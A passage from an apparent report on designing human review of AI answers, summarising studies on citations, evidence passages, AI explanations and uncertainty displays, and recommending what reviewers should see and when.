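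Ordinary links to web pages have had more mixed results. Law and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) adds that, in the same experiment, explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to other work in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

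### Passages or explanations?

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a task similar to the company's reviews. In the study, 162 people judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants saw the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or another AI's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported averages.

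| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Trust in the answering AI (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but they made very different mistakes. People who saw an explanation trusted the AI most and accepted most of its wrong answers. They still did well overall because 70% of the answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those.

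If the company's reviewers behaved like these participants, they would catch about 32 of the 40 errors in the 100 outputs they review when shown paragraphs, but only 16 when shown explanations. That difference is about as large as the gain from sorting by both signals instead of by confidence alone.

The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify the answer, and it usually did so even when the answer was wrong. A prompt that asked for arguments on both sides might work better. The participants were members of the public, not professional reviewers. They only had to compare each answer with its article, so the experiment did not test whether explanatory paragraphs help people notice an outdated document.

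### Does showing uncertainty help?

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information. Others saw it as one percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. They were right 66% of the time without uncertainty information and 62–65% of the time with it. Their confidence in the AI's answers didn't change significantly either, but shading on words raised their agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People shown percentages for each step seem to have relied on them instead of checking. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web less.

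The researchers used the model's uncertainty scores without selecting for quality, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. Better scores might have helped. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people do respond to stated certainty. Participants' confidence in their own decisions was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong.

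### What to put on the reviewer's screen

These results favour using the scores to choose which answers to review, but showing reviewers the evidence instead of the scores. For the notice period, the screen could show the answer, the relevant clause, and the fact that the file is a draft from March. A specific instruction, such as "find out whether a later contract exists", gives the reviewer more information than a grade of 40%. It also keeps source grade and confidence separate, since a low-confidence answer from a reliable file would come with an instruction to reread the clauses.

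Reviewers could see the grade and the confidence only after recording their verdict, so that the scores can't influence it. If the scores and the verdict differ sharply, a second reviewer could look at the answer. Released answers chosen for random checks should appear in the same queue, unmarked. If reviewers know that an answer scored well enough for release, they may approve it too easily, and the audit will underestimate the errors that reach users.
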